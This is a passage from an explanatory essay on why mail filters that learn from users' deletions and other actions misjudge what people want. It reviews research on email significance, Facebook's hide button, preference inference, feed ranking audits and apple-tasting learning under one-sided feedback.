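Each A is an action on the message, and each w is its weight. The researchers chose one set of weights themselves, giving replies more weight than deletions. Some actions, such as pinning a message, counted only if the user had read it first. They got a second set of weights by averaging the opinions of 40 crowd workers. They also trained statistical models on the survey ratings, which could use pairs of actions and the time people took over them.

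The table shows how well each method separated messages rated "insignificant" from all the others. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen significant message a higher score than a randomly chosen insignificant one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Personal mail | Work mail |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user replied | 0.509 | 0.548 |
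| Researchers' weights | 0.661 | 0.592 |
| Crowd workers' weights | 0.601 | 0.610 |
| Trained model, tested on new messages | 0.643 | 0.698 |
| Trained model, tested on new people | 0.638 | 0.666 |

All the methods did better than guessing, but none by a wide margin. The figures for the two sets of weights are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried several cut-offs on the same data and used the best. Training a model helped with work mail, but it did no better than the researchers' own weights with personal mail.

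Agreement with the full five-point scale was weaker. The rank correlation between the weighted scores and people's ratings was between 0.250 and 0.273, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. Trained models reached 0.315 for personal mail and 0.295 for work mail on new messages. For people whose ratings were not used in training, the correlations fell to 0.265 and 0.177, so some of what the models had learned evidently applied only to the people in the training data.

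Alrashed and colleagues then came closer to a working filter by training a model on the log samples to predict a message's weighted score from 35 properties available on arrival, such as whether the sender was in the user's address book. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.265 for personal mail and 0.370 for work mail. They also compared messages in pairs to see whether the model and the user agreed on the differences between them. Agreement was 0.131 for personal mail and 0.339 for work mail, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

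Agreement varied widely around these averages. About 20% of the work users and 10% of the personal users had agreement above 0.667, which researchers often treat as the lowest level that might be reliable. For around a third of the personal users, agreement was below zero. The model tended to put those people's messages in the wrong order, so a mail program that relied on it would have served them worse than one that ordered messages at random.

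Part of the disagreement arose because people did not always give the same message the same rating. They were still fairly consistent. In a check on 998 messages that people had rated several times, usually about four, the ratings of a message had an average entropy of 0.35 bits. Entropy is zero when all the ratings agree and 0.81 when one rating out of four differs. Ratings varied much more among different messages that had received the same common action, such as a long read or a short read, with entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits out of a possible 2.3. The main difficulty seems to be that people do the same things with messages they value very differently.

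People can also want messages that they consider only slightly significant. The survey's instructions described a "slightly significant" message as one that a person would like to look at within a week, might skim once and would probably not return to. Ana might give that rating to many of the school's notices, though she wants all of them. The category closest to unwanted mail is "insignificant", which covered messages that the user usually ignored or did not even wish to read. The AUC figures are therefore more relevant to a mail filter than the correlations with the full scale.

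Other research also suggests that people act on mail for reasons besides its importance. *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior* (Yang, Dumais and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey that Dabbish and others published in 2005, in which 121 people at a university rated messages and reported what they did with them. According to Alrashed and colleagues, respondents answered social messages and requests for information even when these were unimportant for their work. *Understanding Email Interactivity and Predicting User Response to Email* (Roy, Pal and colleagues, 2018) adds that the sender's characteristics accounted for a further 15% of the variation in how likely people were to respond. A reply may therefore reflect the relationship between two people more than the value of the message.

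Di Castro, Karnin and colleagues (2016), in *You've got Mail, and Here is What you Could do With It!*, had far more data. According to Yang and colleagues, they used the mail of more than 100,000 Yahoo users who had agreed to take part and trained models to predict whether a user would read a message, reply to it, delete it or delete it unread. Roy and colleagues point out that the aim was to predict these actions, not how important the message was to the user.

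### Facebook's "hide" button

Facebook had the same problem with a button that looks much less ambiguous than deletion. The button lets users hide a story in their News Feed, the stream of posts the company selects for them. Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) explains that the company takes hiding one story as a sign that the user is less interested in future posts from the person who shared it.

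A year earlier, two Facebook employees had described users for whom this conclusion was often wrong. In *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*, Tas and Wang (2015) wrote that most people hide stories only occasionally, and that when they do, it is usually a strong sign that they did not want to see the post. But a small group hid a very large number of stories, and some people hid almost every post, including ones they had already liked or commented on. These people might still want to see similar stories, so Facebook gave “hide” less weight for this group only.

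Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed* reports, citing an article in Slate, that about 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. On average, each of them hid more than a hundred times as many stories as each other user did. A small part of this group hid nearly everything, to show that they had finished with a story, the way other people use "delete" or "archive" in an email inbox. If a company trained one model on everyone's hides and counted each hide equally, a small minority with unusual habits would supply most of the model's negative examples.

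Tas and Wang reported that people in the affected group began to see more stories from their friends and the Pages they followed. They said this helped these people see more of what interested them, but gave no measurements. They also expected the total number of hidden stories to rise, because people who hide almost everything would now have more to hide. Anyone who judged the new weighting by counting hides would have concluded that it had made the feed worse.

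A mail provider could make the same correction for people who delete almost everything, like the last user in the table of invented users. But it might not help Ana. If she habitually deletes mail from the school but deletes other mail at an ordinary rate, her overall deletion rate would not reveal the habit. Facebook noticed its problem because people had liked or commented on stories they then hid. The nearest equivalent for Ana would be a record that she had opened the attached form or followed a link before deleting the notice.

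## Whether habits can reveal what a person wants

If a mail provider had a complete record of Ana's behaviour, including every message she opened, form she filled in and link she followed before she pressed "delete", it could predict her next deletion almost perfectly. That would not show whether it could also work out what she wants.

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference and associated with Paul Samuelson. On this view, if a person takes one option when she could have had another, she prefers the one she took. The inference is sound when she knows what the options are, attends to them and chooses consistently. Someone who has never looked in the quarantine folder has not chosen to leave its contents there, and someone who clears forty messages with one keystroke has not compared them. If Ana would keep the theatre's newsletter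 over the shop's in the morning but the shop's over the theatre's at night, her choices do not reveal a single order of preference.

Even when all three conditions hold, a choice only reveals a preference among the options on offer. When Ana deletes a notice she has just read, she chooses between keeping it and removing it. She was never offered the choice of whether to receive it, which is the choice her filter makes for her. A strict believer in revealed preference should therefore conclude only, and correctly, that Ana prefers an inbox without old notices. Her use of an unsubscribe link would be better evidence, because the link offers roughly the same choice that the filter makes.

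*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the general mistake as predicting one thing while hoping for another. For example, designers train a recommender to predict clicks and hope that it has identified preferences.

### Two descriptions of Ana

It might seem that enough behaviour, observed in enough situations, would settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it would not. They divide an explanation of someone's conduct into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns those wants into conduct, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes. If π is the full list of what she would do in every situation, then the pair explains her conduct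 when

p(R) = π

Suppose Ana opens the school's notice every week, signs the form and presses "delete". Two combinations of preference and habit could explain this. In the first, she values the notices, and she habitually deletes each message once she has done what it asks. In the second, she would rather never hear from the school, but she feels obliged to check each notice for something to sign before she gets rid of it. A filter that delivers the notices serves her well in the first case and annoys her in the second.

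If the notices stopped and Ana phoned the school to ask why, the first description would look better. But someone who held the second could reply that guilt made her phone. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reply of this kind is always available, because for any behavior π and any set of wants R, there is a planner (a rule that turns wants into behavior) that produces π from R. Their proof uses a planner that ignores R and always produces π. The result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a longer log would not help.

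The guilt story sounds contrived, but preferring simpler explanations can favor absurd ones instead. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce π, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for π alone. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum. One is that Ana wants nothing and simply follows π. Another is that she always wants to do exactly what she is doing, so she deletes a notice for the sake of deleting it.

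Reversing an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. If we replace every want in the first description of Ana with its opposite, and give her a planner that always pursues what she wants least, she behaves the same way. So we cannot use a preference for short programs to distinguish a woman who wants the notices from one who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wants.

The rest of their argument is less rigorous, as they acknowledge. They conjecture that any account most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's many biases and their strengths. The result also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible account of Ana is the shortest program, but only if they already knew that account.

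### Assumptions that restore the inference

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They hope a few minimal assumptions of this kind, with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option and make random mistakes. Random mistakes would average out over a long record, but Ana systematically deletes mail she wanted once she has finished with it. Under this assumption, she appears to dislike that mail, and a longer record strengthens this wrong conclusion.

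A mail filter would need different assumptions:

- When Ana answers a question about a message or rescues one from quarantine, she usually means it and knows what the message is.
- She treats wanted and unwanted mail differently, at rates the filter can estimate. These are the rates behind the likelihood ratio of a deletion.
- Those rates stay much the same for long enough to measure them.
- Messages that the filter treats as similar are worth about the same to her.

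The first assumption makes it possible to check the others. A provider that trusts Ana's answers can ask her about a sample of deleted messages to estimate how often she deletes mail she wanted, and can ask again a few months later. It can also check whether she gives similar answers about messages from the same sender. Observing more of her behaviour cannot establish the first assumption, because her answers are also behaviour. A provider that defines wanted mail as what she would choose if asked with full knowledge has already made that assumption.

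This makes the theorem less damaging to mail filters than it first appears. It rules out inference without assumptions, which no designer attempts, and most people would make the assumptions above about a neighbour. Assistance games, in which a system acts for a person while uncertain about what she wants, also need some assumption about how her behaviour relates to her wants.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

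Most people have some experience of acting against their own wishes, so the second Ana and her guilt are less far-fetched than they may seem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

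Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves that share one stream of behaviour. The user looks through a series of items, such as posts or videos. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, that item makes the user go straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self wants to continue. The researchers call this property "moreishness".

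A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts while the reflective self is interested, for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. The second lasts until the impulse lets go, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the phases gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. In the examples below, v is 3 and W is 1.

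| Lasting interest (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

As the content becomes more moreish, visits grow longer and the user gets less from them, until she suddenly quits. When moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. Someone reading a log can't tell from the length of a visit how much the user gained. The third and last rows both show visits of five items, but one user gains ten times as much as the other.

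The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but goes wrong because it measures happiness by use. Use is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If the value varies, people may stay longer just because something takes longer, as with a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the length of visits with users' answers to satisfaction surveys. As visits get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if impulse tends to outlast interest, and eventually rises if interest tends to outlast impulse.

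The model concerns consumption, so it does not directly describe a mail filter that learns from deletions. It is closer to a filter that learns from openings, since a subject line such as "Last chance!" can get someone to open a message they would rather not have received. Ana's quick self does the reverse and deletes mail that her reflective self wants. In both cases, a single count combines actions with different causes.

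### Choices made in a hurry

If quick choices are worse evidence of what a person wants than slow ones, a system trained on quick choices should misjudge people more. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this using people's tendency to favour members of their own group, a bias that many would disown.

In the first experiment, 981 people each picked four films from a set of 42, which appeared three at a time with recommendations from strangers. The researchers assigned the strangers' names at random, so a name could suggest race and gender but carried no information about the film. They told some participants that they had five minutes and that this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had fifteen minutes and that this was plenty.

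Participants chose about 18% of the films that members of another group recommended. Those in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For unhurried participants, the difference was 1.4 points, which was only marginally significant. Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking program on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same people, whose choices they had left out of the training. The program trained on hurried choices ranked recommendations from a person's own group 2.7 places higher than the rest, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

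A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Favouritism came to 0.5 points among those in a hurry and 0.8 points among the others, neither statistically distinguishable from zero, but the programs trained on these choices still moved recommendations from the person's own group up by 3.3 and 1.9 places. Agan and colleagues explain that a program averages over many similar choices, which removes noise that can hide a small bias, and that a ranking turns small differences in probability into whole places. The result supports their claim that programs can magnify a bias. It gives little support to their claim about haste, since the hurried men showed no more favouritism than the unhurried ones, and a program could magnify a chance difference in the same way. Agan (2025), in *Automating Automaticity*, has registered an online experiment to test the claim about haste.

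The researchers also compared two of Facebook's algorithms. They asked 662 American users how much they wanted to see each of their friends' posts among the first 60 items in News Feed. The ranking partly followed these preferences, but it also favoured friends of the user's own race. Own-race friends' posts in the quarter that users least wanted to see ranked nearly as high as other friends' posts in the next quarter up. For People You May Know, which suggests new friends, the researchers found no detectable bias among 436 users. In a separate survey, 300 people reported giving more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post. The pattern was similar in India, where the study compared Hindus and Muslims. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison fits the theory but does not isolate haste as the cause of the difference.

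The natural application for a mail filter is to give slow actions more weight than fast ones. Ana clears her inbox quickly on the train, but she puts more thought into searching for an old message, adding a sender to her contacts or dragging something out of quarantine.

### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Twitter, now X, let users switch between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used the chronological feed as a baseline for judging the ranked one. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets from each of their two feeds. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when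 they used Twitter. This is close to asking people which mail they want to receive.

On average, people rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher than those in the baseline, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The ranked feed contained more tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) or hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service. So the increase in use was considerably clearer than any gain in what people said they wanted. The two-selves model predicts this pattern when impulse drives part of the use.

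The audit, which Milli and colleagues published in a journal in March 2025, has limits. Its participants were younger than Twitter's users in general and more often Democrats, and they judged twenty tweets one at a time, which is unlike scrolling. The researchers also point out that earlier recommendations had influenced whom people followed, and therefore the baseline. They compared the ranking with no ranking, not with an older version of itself, so they measured a gap between what people want and what they get but didn't show that learning had widened it.

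Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the source of the gap between users' values and those in their feeds. In autumn 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and used a language model to label the personal values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. They compared these with the values the users said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own, so on average it favoured posts expressing values they cared about less.

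The correlation between engagement and people's stated values depended heavily on the type of engagement. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 for likes and reposts. For replies it was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but according to code that Twitter released in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

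Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which people argue with posts they object to and then receive more of them. They had only 961 labeled actions from 149 people, and they say the causal claim still needs testing. In a repeat of the study, the correlation between promoted values and stated values was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

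Someone has to decide how much a reply, a click or a deletion should count as evidence of what a user wants. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposed estimating these weights from one action whose meaning is clear. The researchers used the "See less often" option on notifications in which Twitter recommended tweets, and assumed that nobody pressed it for a tweet they valued.

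A simplified version for mail shows how this works. Suppose a program offers a "less like this" button whenever somebody deletes or archives a message, and people press it only for unwanted messages. They press it for 1.2% of the messages they delete, 0.2% of those they archive and 1% of all these messages together. If half of all the messages are unwanted, then people press the button for 2% of unwanted messages. When that rate is the same after deleting as after archiving, a simple division gives the share of each group that is unwanted:

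deleted: 1.2% / 2% = 60%

archived: 0.2% / 2% = 10%

A button that people hardly ever press has provided an estimate of what a deletion means, without anyone choosing a weight by hand.

The method depends on knowing what leads people to press "See less often." Twitter users were more likely to press it after they had opened a notification, presumably because they needed to see what it was. When Milli and colleagues left this connection out of their model, a click lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the tweet from a starting point of 0.5 to 0.32. When they included it, a click raised the probability to 0.65. A naive Bayes model gave a probability of zero for nearly every action.

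In the full model, following a link raised the probability to 0.84 and replying raised it to 0.93. The researchers judged the model mainly by whether such results looked reasonable, and mentioned user surveys as a further check. Epstein and colleagues' findings about people's values now make the figure for replies look doubtful. The two studies measured different things, since someone may value a post because it gives her something to argue with. But the button could also be misleading if people who are angry at a tweet reply to it and never press "See less often".

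Two further problems arise with mail. The starting assumption that half the messages are unwanted matters much more to a filter, which compares a probability with a threshold, than to a feed, which only needs to put items in order. If only a quarter of the messages were unwanted, the same presses would imply that 30% of deleted messages were unwanted, instead of 60%. The estimate is also an average over many people, so it would still be wrong about Ana and the school.

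### The case for behaviour

Stated wishes are not a safe replacement for habits either, partly because they are scarce. Kleinberg and colleagues note that satisfaction surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than records of use, and Ana has never answered a question about her mail. A filter that relied on her answers would learn very little and would adapt late when her interests changed.

What people say they want can also describe the person they would like to be. For example, a subscriber might insist that she wants to keep up with a series of long essays but delete every issue unread. Answers depend on circumstances too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed people's answers.

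The Twitter audit shows a different difficulty, which is that asking people to reflect on what they wanted did not remove their bias. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged and built a feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed built on people's answers might therefore show them less that they disagree with. The researchers caution that they had few tweets to choose from, and that people might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were more of them.

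Users also rated the selection made by behaviour-based ranking slightly higher overall than the unranked feed, and Facebook's rankings partly agreed with what people said they wanted to see. On X, likes and reposts matched people's stated values much better than replies did. But Milli, Belli and Hardt decided against treating Twitter's equivalent of a like as a sure sign of value, because people also used it to save a tweet for later or to end a conversation.

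## Learning only from the mail that is let through

Ana can open, answer or delete a message only if the filter delivers it or she goes looking for it. Nearly everything the filter learns from her behaviour therefore comes from mail it has already judged acceptable, a pattern called one-sided feedback. Ana can report an advertisement that the filter delivers by mistake, but if it wrongly blocks a school notice, she probably does nothing because she doesn't know the notice exists.

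The missing corrections also make the filter look more accurate than it is. Suppose in one month it delivers 400 messages, of which 12 are unwanted, and blocks 100, of which 20 are wanted. Ana reports the 12 and never opens the quarantine. The filter's record shows 12 errors in 500 messages, or 2.4%, but it actually made 32, or 6.4%. Every recorded error is an unwanted message in the inbox, so an engineer relying on this record would conclude that the filter was too lenient. Lowering the threshold for blocking would improve the record by removing some of the 12 visible errors, but it would also add to the 20 invisible ones.

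A filter can make this worse by using Ana's silence as confirmation that it classified the blocked messages correctly, which is a form of self-training. But it can go wrong even if it doesn't use her silence as evidence.

### How a block becomes permanent

Suppose a filter permanently blocks a sender after five deletions in a row. Ana wants the weekly email she gets from the town library. She deletes 60% of the issues, and deleting one doesn't make her more or less likely to delete the next.

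The chance that she deletes any particular five issues in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. That may seem low enough to be safe, but every new issue is another chance to complete a run of five. Let p be the share she deletes and Eₖ the average number of issues until she has deleted k in a row. To complete a run of k, she must first complete a run of k − 1, and then one more issue arrives. With probability p she deletes it and the run is complete. Otherwise she starts again from nothing. So

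Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ, which gives Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/p

Starting from E₀ = 0 with p = 0.6, the averages for runs of one to five are 1.7, 4.4, 9.1, 16.8 and 29.7. The general formula for five is

E₅ = (1 − p⁵)/((1 − p)p⁵) = 0.922/(0.4 × 0.0778) ≈ 29.7

On average, the filter blocks the library after about 30 issues, or seven months. The chance of a block is just over 50% by the 22nd issue and about 85% after a year, and it approaches 100% as the library sends more issues. Ana can postpone the block by keeping an issue, which resets the count, but she can't reverse it afterwards because she no longer receives any issues to keep.

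The rule quickly blocks wanted senders if the user deletes most of their messages, a problem we would miss if we tested it only on unwanted mail. If Ana deletes 90% of an unwanted sender's messages, the filter blocks that sender after about seven messages. For someone who deletes only 5% of wanted mail, the rule is nearly harmless, since it would take more than three million messages on average to block a wanted sender. For someone who deletes 97% of wanted mail, it takes between five and six messages on average. The filter would block the school, whose notices Ana always deletes, after the fifth notice.

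Suppose the filter still delivers one blocked message in ten, chosen at random, and lifts the block as soon as Ana keeps one. Each issue from the library then has a 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% chance of ending the block, so the block lasts 25 issues on average. Ana misses 22.5 of these. The library then reaches her inbox for an average of about 29.7 issues before the next block. In the long run she misses 22.5 of every 54.7 issues, or 41%, instead of all of them.

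The checks also let in unwanted mail. The table shows the same calculation for the library and for an unwanted sender whose mail Ana deletes 90% of the time.

| Share of blocked mail still delivered | Library issues lost in the long run | Unwanted sender's messages delivered in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 16% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 63% |

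None of these settings is good. Delivering a few blocked messages makes each block on the library temporary, but the filter still blocks wanted senders too easily, so the library's messages keep disappearing and coming back. The school's block never lifts, because Ana deletes every notice, including any that the filter delivers as a check. Checks give a filter evidence it lacked, but they don't correct how it interprets that evidence.

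### Apple tasting

Computer scientists study this problem under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the toy problem behind the name, in which someone in a packaging plant must learn to recognise bad apples by sight. Tasting an apple is the only way to find out whether it is bad, but a tasted apple cannot be sold.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long modelled this mathematically in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). Cases arrive one at a time, and the learner accepts or rejects each one, as a mail filter delivers or blocks each message. The learner finds out the right answer only for the cases it accepts. If it always follows its best guess, it may never discover that one of its rejections was wrong, so it has to accept some cases that it expects to be bad.

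Their method starts with a learner designed for full feedback and overrules some of its rejections at random. According to Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, the chance of overruling a rejection decreases over time. A version with a fixed chance r is easier to analyse. Suppose that with full feedback the original learner would wrongly deliver at most A messages and wrongly block at most B, however long it ran, and that it changes only when it finds out about a mistake. Over T messages, the new learner makes mistakes in three ways:

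- It wrongly delivers at most A messages on its own judgement, because it learns from each of these at once.
- It repeats each wrongful block until a random check exposes it, which takes 1/r attempts on average. There are at most B to expose, so this costs at most B/r mistakes.
- It delivers unwanted messages as checks, at most rT of them on average.

Adding these up gives

expected mistakes ≤ A + B/r + rT

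More checks make the second term smaller and the third larger. The total is lowest when r = √(B/T), which gives

expected mistakes ≤ A + 2√(TB)

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the same bound for Helmbold and colleagues' method. If A is 10 and B is 4, a filter handling 10,000 messages should deliver 2% of those it would otherwise block, and it makes at most 410 mistakes on average, compared with at most 14 with full feedback. For 40,000 messages, the best rate is 1% and the limit is 810 mistakes. Four times as much mail brings about twice as many mistakes, so the error rate falls by about half, but the filter keeps making mistakes.

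The bound gives equal weight to losing a school notice and letting an advertisement into the inbox. If losing a wanted message were 25 times worse, the second term would become 25B/r and the best rate of checking would be five times as high. The model also assumes that accepting a case reveals the truth about it, as biting into an apple reveals whether it is good. When Ana deletes a delivered message, the filter gets much weaker evidence of whether she wanted it.

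### How fast the mistakes must grow

Raman and colleagues asked how well any method could do in the worst case. They first assumed that at least one of the rules the filter could learn perfectly matches what the user wants. Depending on the set of rules, the expected number of mistakes then stays below a fixed limit, grows as the square root of the number of messages, or grows in proportion to the number of messages. Square-root growth never occurs with full feedback, so it results from the filter getting feedback only on the mail it lets through.

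Two of their examples can be restated in terms of mail. Ben wants messages from exactly one sender out of an unlimited number, and Carla wants messages from everyone except one sender. Each filter has to learn which sender that is. With full feedback, either filter can learn this from a single mistake. With one-sided feedback, Carla's filter can still do so by delivering everything until an unwanted message reveals the sender to block. If Ben's filter blocked everything, it would never find the sender he wants, so it has to keep trying senders, and its mistakes grow as the square root of the number of messages. The bound above, with A = 0 and B = 1, allows up to 200 mistakes over 10,000 messages.

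This depends on the number of senders being unlimited. If Ben's mail could come from only 1,000 senders, the filter could deliver one message from each until it found the right sender. It would make at most 999 mistakes, which is a fixed limit, though a large one.

If the set of rules is so flexible that past messages never determine how to treat the next one, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of messages, even with full feedback.

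Often no rule fits perfectly, since people are inconsistent. For this case, Raman and colleagues compared the learner with the best single rule chosen with hindsight. They proved that the learner can make at most 3√(LT ln T) more mistakes than that rule, where L, the Littlestone dimension, measures how flexible the set of rules is. This answered a question that Helmbold and colleagues had left open. But the guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a filter that learns from deletions, because a "mistake" here is a disagreement with the feedback. If the feedback consists of Ana's deletions, the best rule is the one that best predicts them, even though it blocks mail from the school.

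In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) later showed that a learner doesn't need random checks when a perfect rule exists. Their method is deterministic, and its mistakes grow no faster than √(LT log T). A mail provider could therefore get similar guarantees from a filter whose decisions it can reproduce exactly.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner see all the cases in advance and choose the order in which to judge them, as a company does when it reads a pile of applications and decides whom to interview next. This setup would suit a mail program that works through a full quarantine better than one that sorts messages as they arrive. Choosing the order adds a fourth possibility, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. It doesn't help much with Ben's mail,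 where the mistakes still grow roughly as the square root of the number of cases.

### Filters that change only after a mistake

Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, studied learners for settings such as spam filtering in which users never check mail marked as spam. He reported that one-sided feedback can severely impair learners that change only after a mistake. The classic example is the perceptron, which classifies a message by adding up the weights of its words and changes those weights only when it misclassifies the message.

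For example, suppose the filter delivers any message with a score above zero, and the weights are 0 for "free", 1 for "Friday" and 1 for "pupils". The school's notice about free flu vaccinations on Friday contains all three words and scores 2. An advertisement for free pizza on Friday scores 1, so the filter delivers both. Ana reports the advertisement, and the filter subtracts 1 from the weights of "free" and "Friday". The next school notice with all three words scores −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the filter blocks it.

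With full feedback, the filter would be corrected for this mistake and add 1 to the weight of each word in the notice. It would then deliver the advertisement once more, update its weights again, and end up sorting both messages properly. With one-sided feedback, the mistake is never corrected. The filter is corrected only when it delivers an unwanted message, so its weights can fall but never rise. Since the number of times a word occurs in a message can't be negative, no message's score ever goes up. The set of messages the filter would block can therefore only grow, however many wanted messages Ana receives.

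The apple-tasting method would fix this by delivering blocked messages at random, but Sculley found that it may require more labels than a filter needs in practice. He tested two alternatives, including Label Efficient learning, a form of active learning in which the system selects the messages for the user to label. The chance of selecting a message depends on its score, so the filter can check mostly doubtful messages and little obvious junk.

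His other alternative was a margin-based learner without any special adjustment. Such a learner also changes after a correct verdict if the score was too close to the threshold. In the example above, it might add 1 to the weight of each word when Ana keeps the first notice, because a score of 2 is too close to zero. After the pizza advertisement, the notice would still score 3 and reach her inbox. This learner can raise weights as well as lower them, using evidence from ordinary deliveries.

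Sculley reported that both alternatives could be significantly more effective than the apple-tasting method, even when one kind of message was rare. He found the unmodified learner's success somewhat surprising. It is consistent with the theory, because Helmbold and colleagues' bound has to hold for the most difficult possible sequence of messages, and ordinary mail is seldom that difficult. But the margin-based learner protects a sender only while some of that sender's messages still get through.

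### A sender the filter never tries again

Jiang and colleagues proved that a learner of this general type can fail permanently. They analysed a greedy learner, which accepts a case whenever its current estimate of the case's value is above a cutoff, and updates its estimates only from accepted cases. In their proof, one case in ten is of a kind that shares no features with the others. The true value of this kind is slightly above the cutoff, so the learner should accept it, but each observation of that value includes random noise.

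Suppose the school's notices are of this kind and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After 25 notices, the filter's estimate of their value has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2. If their true value is 0.1 above the cutoff, there is a 31% chance that the estimate falls below it. After 100 notices, the chance is still 16%. Once the estimate falls below the cutoff, the filter rejects every later notice. Other mail can't correct the estimate, because it shares no features with the notices. The total loss then grows in proportion to the time the filter runs.

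This proof and Sculley's experiments can be reconciled, because a filter can make few mistakes overall and still lose all the mail from one or two senders. Filter tests usually add up errors over a whole mailbox, which gives little weight to such a loss. To Ana, losing all of the school's notices for a year may matter more than the same number of errors spread over forty senders.

To remedy this, Jiang and colleagues add a bonus to each estimate, which is larger when the estimate is more uncertain. The learner accepts a case if the estimate plus the bonus is above the cutoff. When the filter has seen few messages like a new one, the bonus is large and the message probably gets through. As evidence about that kind of message accumulates, the bonus shrinks and the decision depends mostly on the estimate. The researchers compared this method with a learner that accepts everything at first and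 then stops learning. By their bounds, halving the average loss takes about four times as many cases with the bonus and about eight times as many with the other method.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the bonus on ten public datasets, which included bank marketing, credit decisions and reoffending but no mail. Each learner started with 5% of the data and then received outcomes only for the cases it accepted. The main results cover two kinds of model and two cutoffs for each dataset. Their method had the lowest loss in 33 of these 40 comparisons.

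The gain varied a great deal. On the bank-marketing data with the middle cutoff, the greedy learner had a loss of 164 with a linear model, and the new method had a loss of 75. With a logistic model, their losses were practically the same, at 23.22 and 23.23. Adding the same bonus to every estimate, and shrinking it over time, reduced the linear model's loss to 86. Accepting cases at random, an approach based on apple tasting, reduced it only to 118. The uniform bonus also beat random acceptance on the other nine datasets with a linear model and the middle cutoff. This agrees with Sculley's finding that checks do more good when a system concentrates them on doubtful cases.

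Jiang and colleagues tuned every method except the greedy one separately for each dataset, so these results slightly favour the tuned methods. They also judged the decisions against a model fitted to the whole dataset, so a low loss means close agreement with that model, not necessarily with the truth.

### Users who open the spam folder

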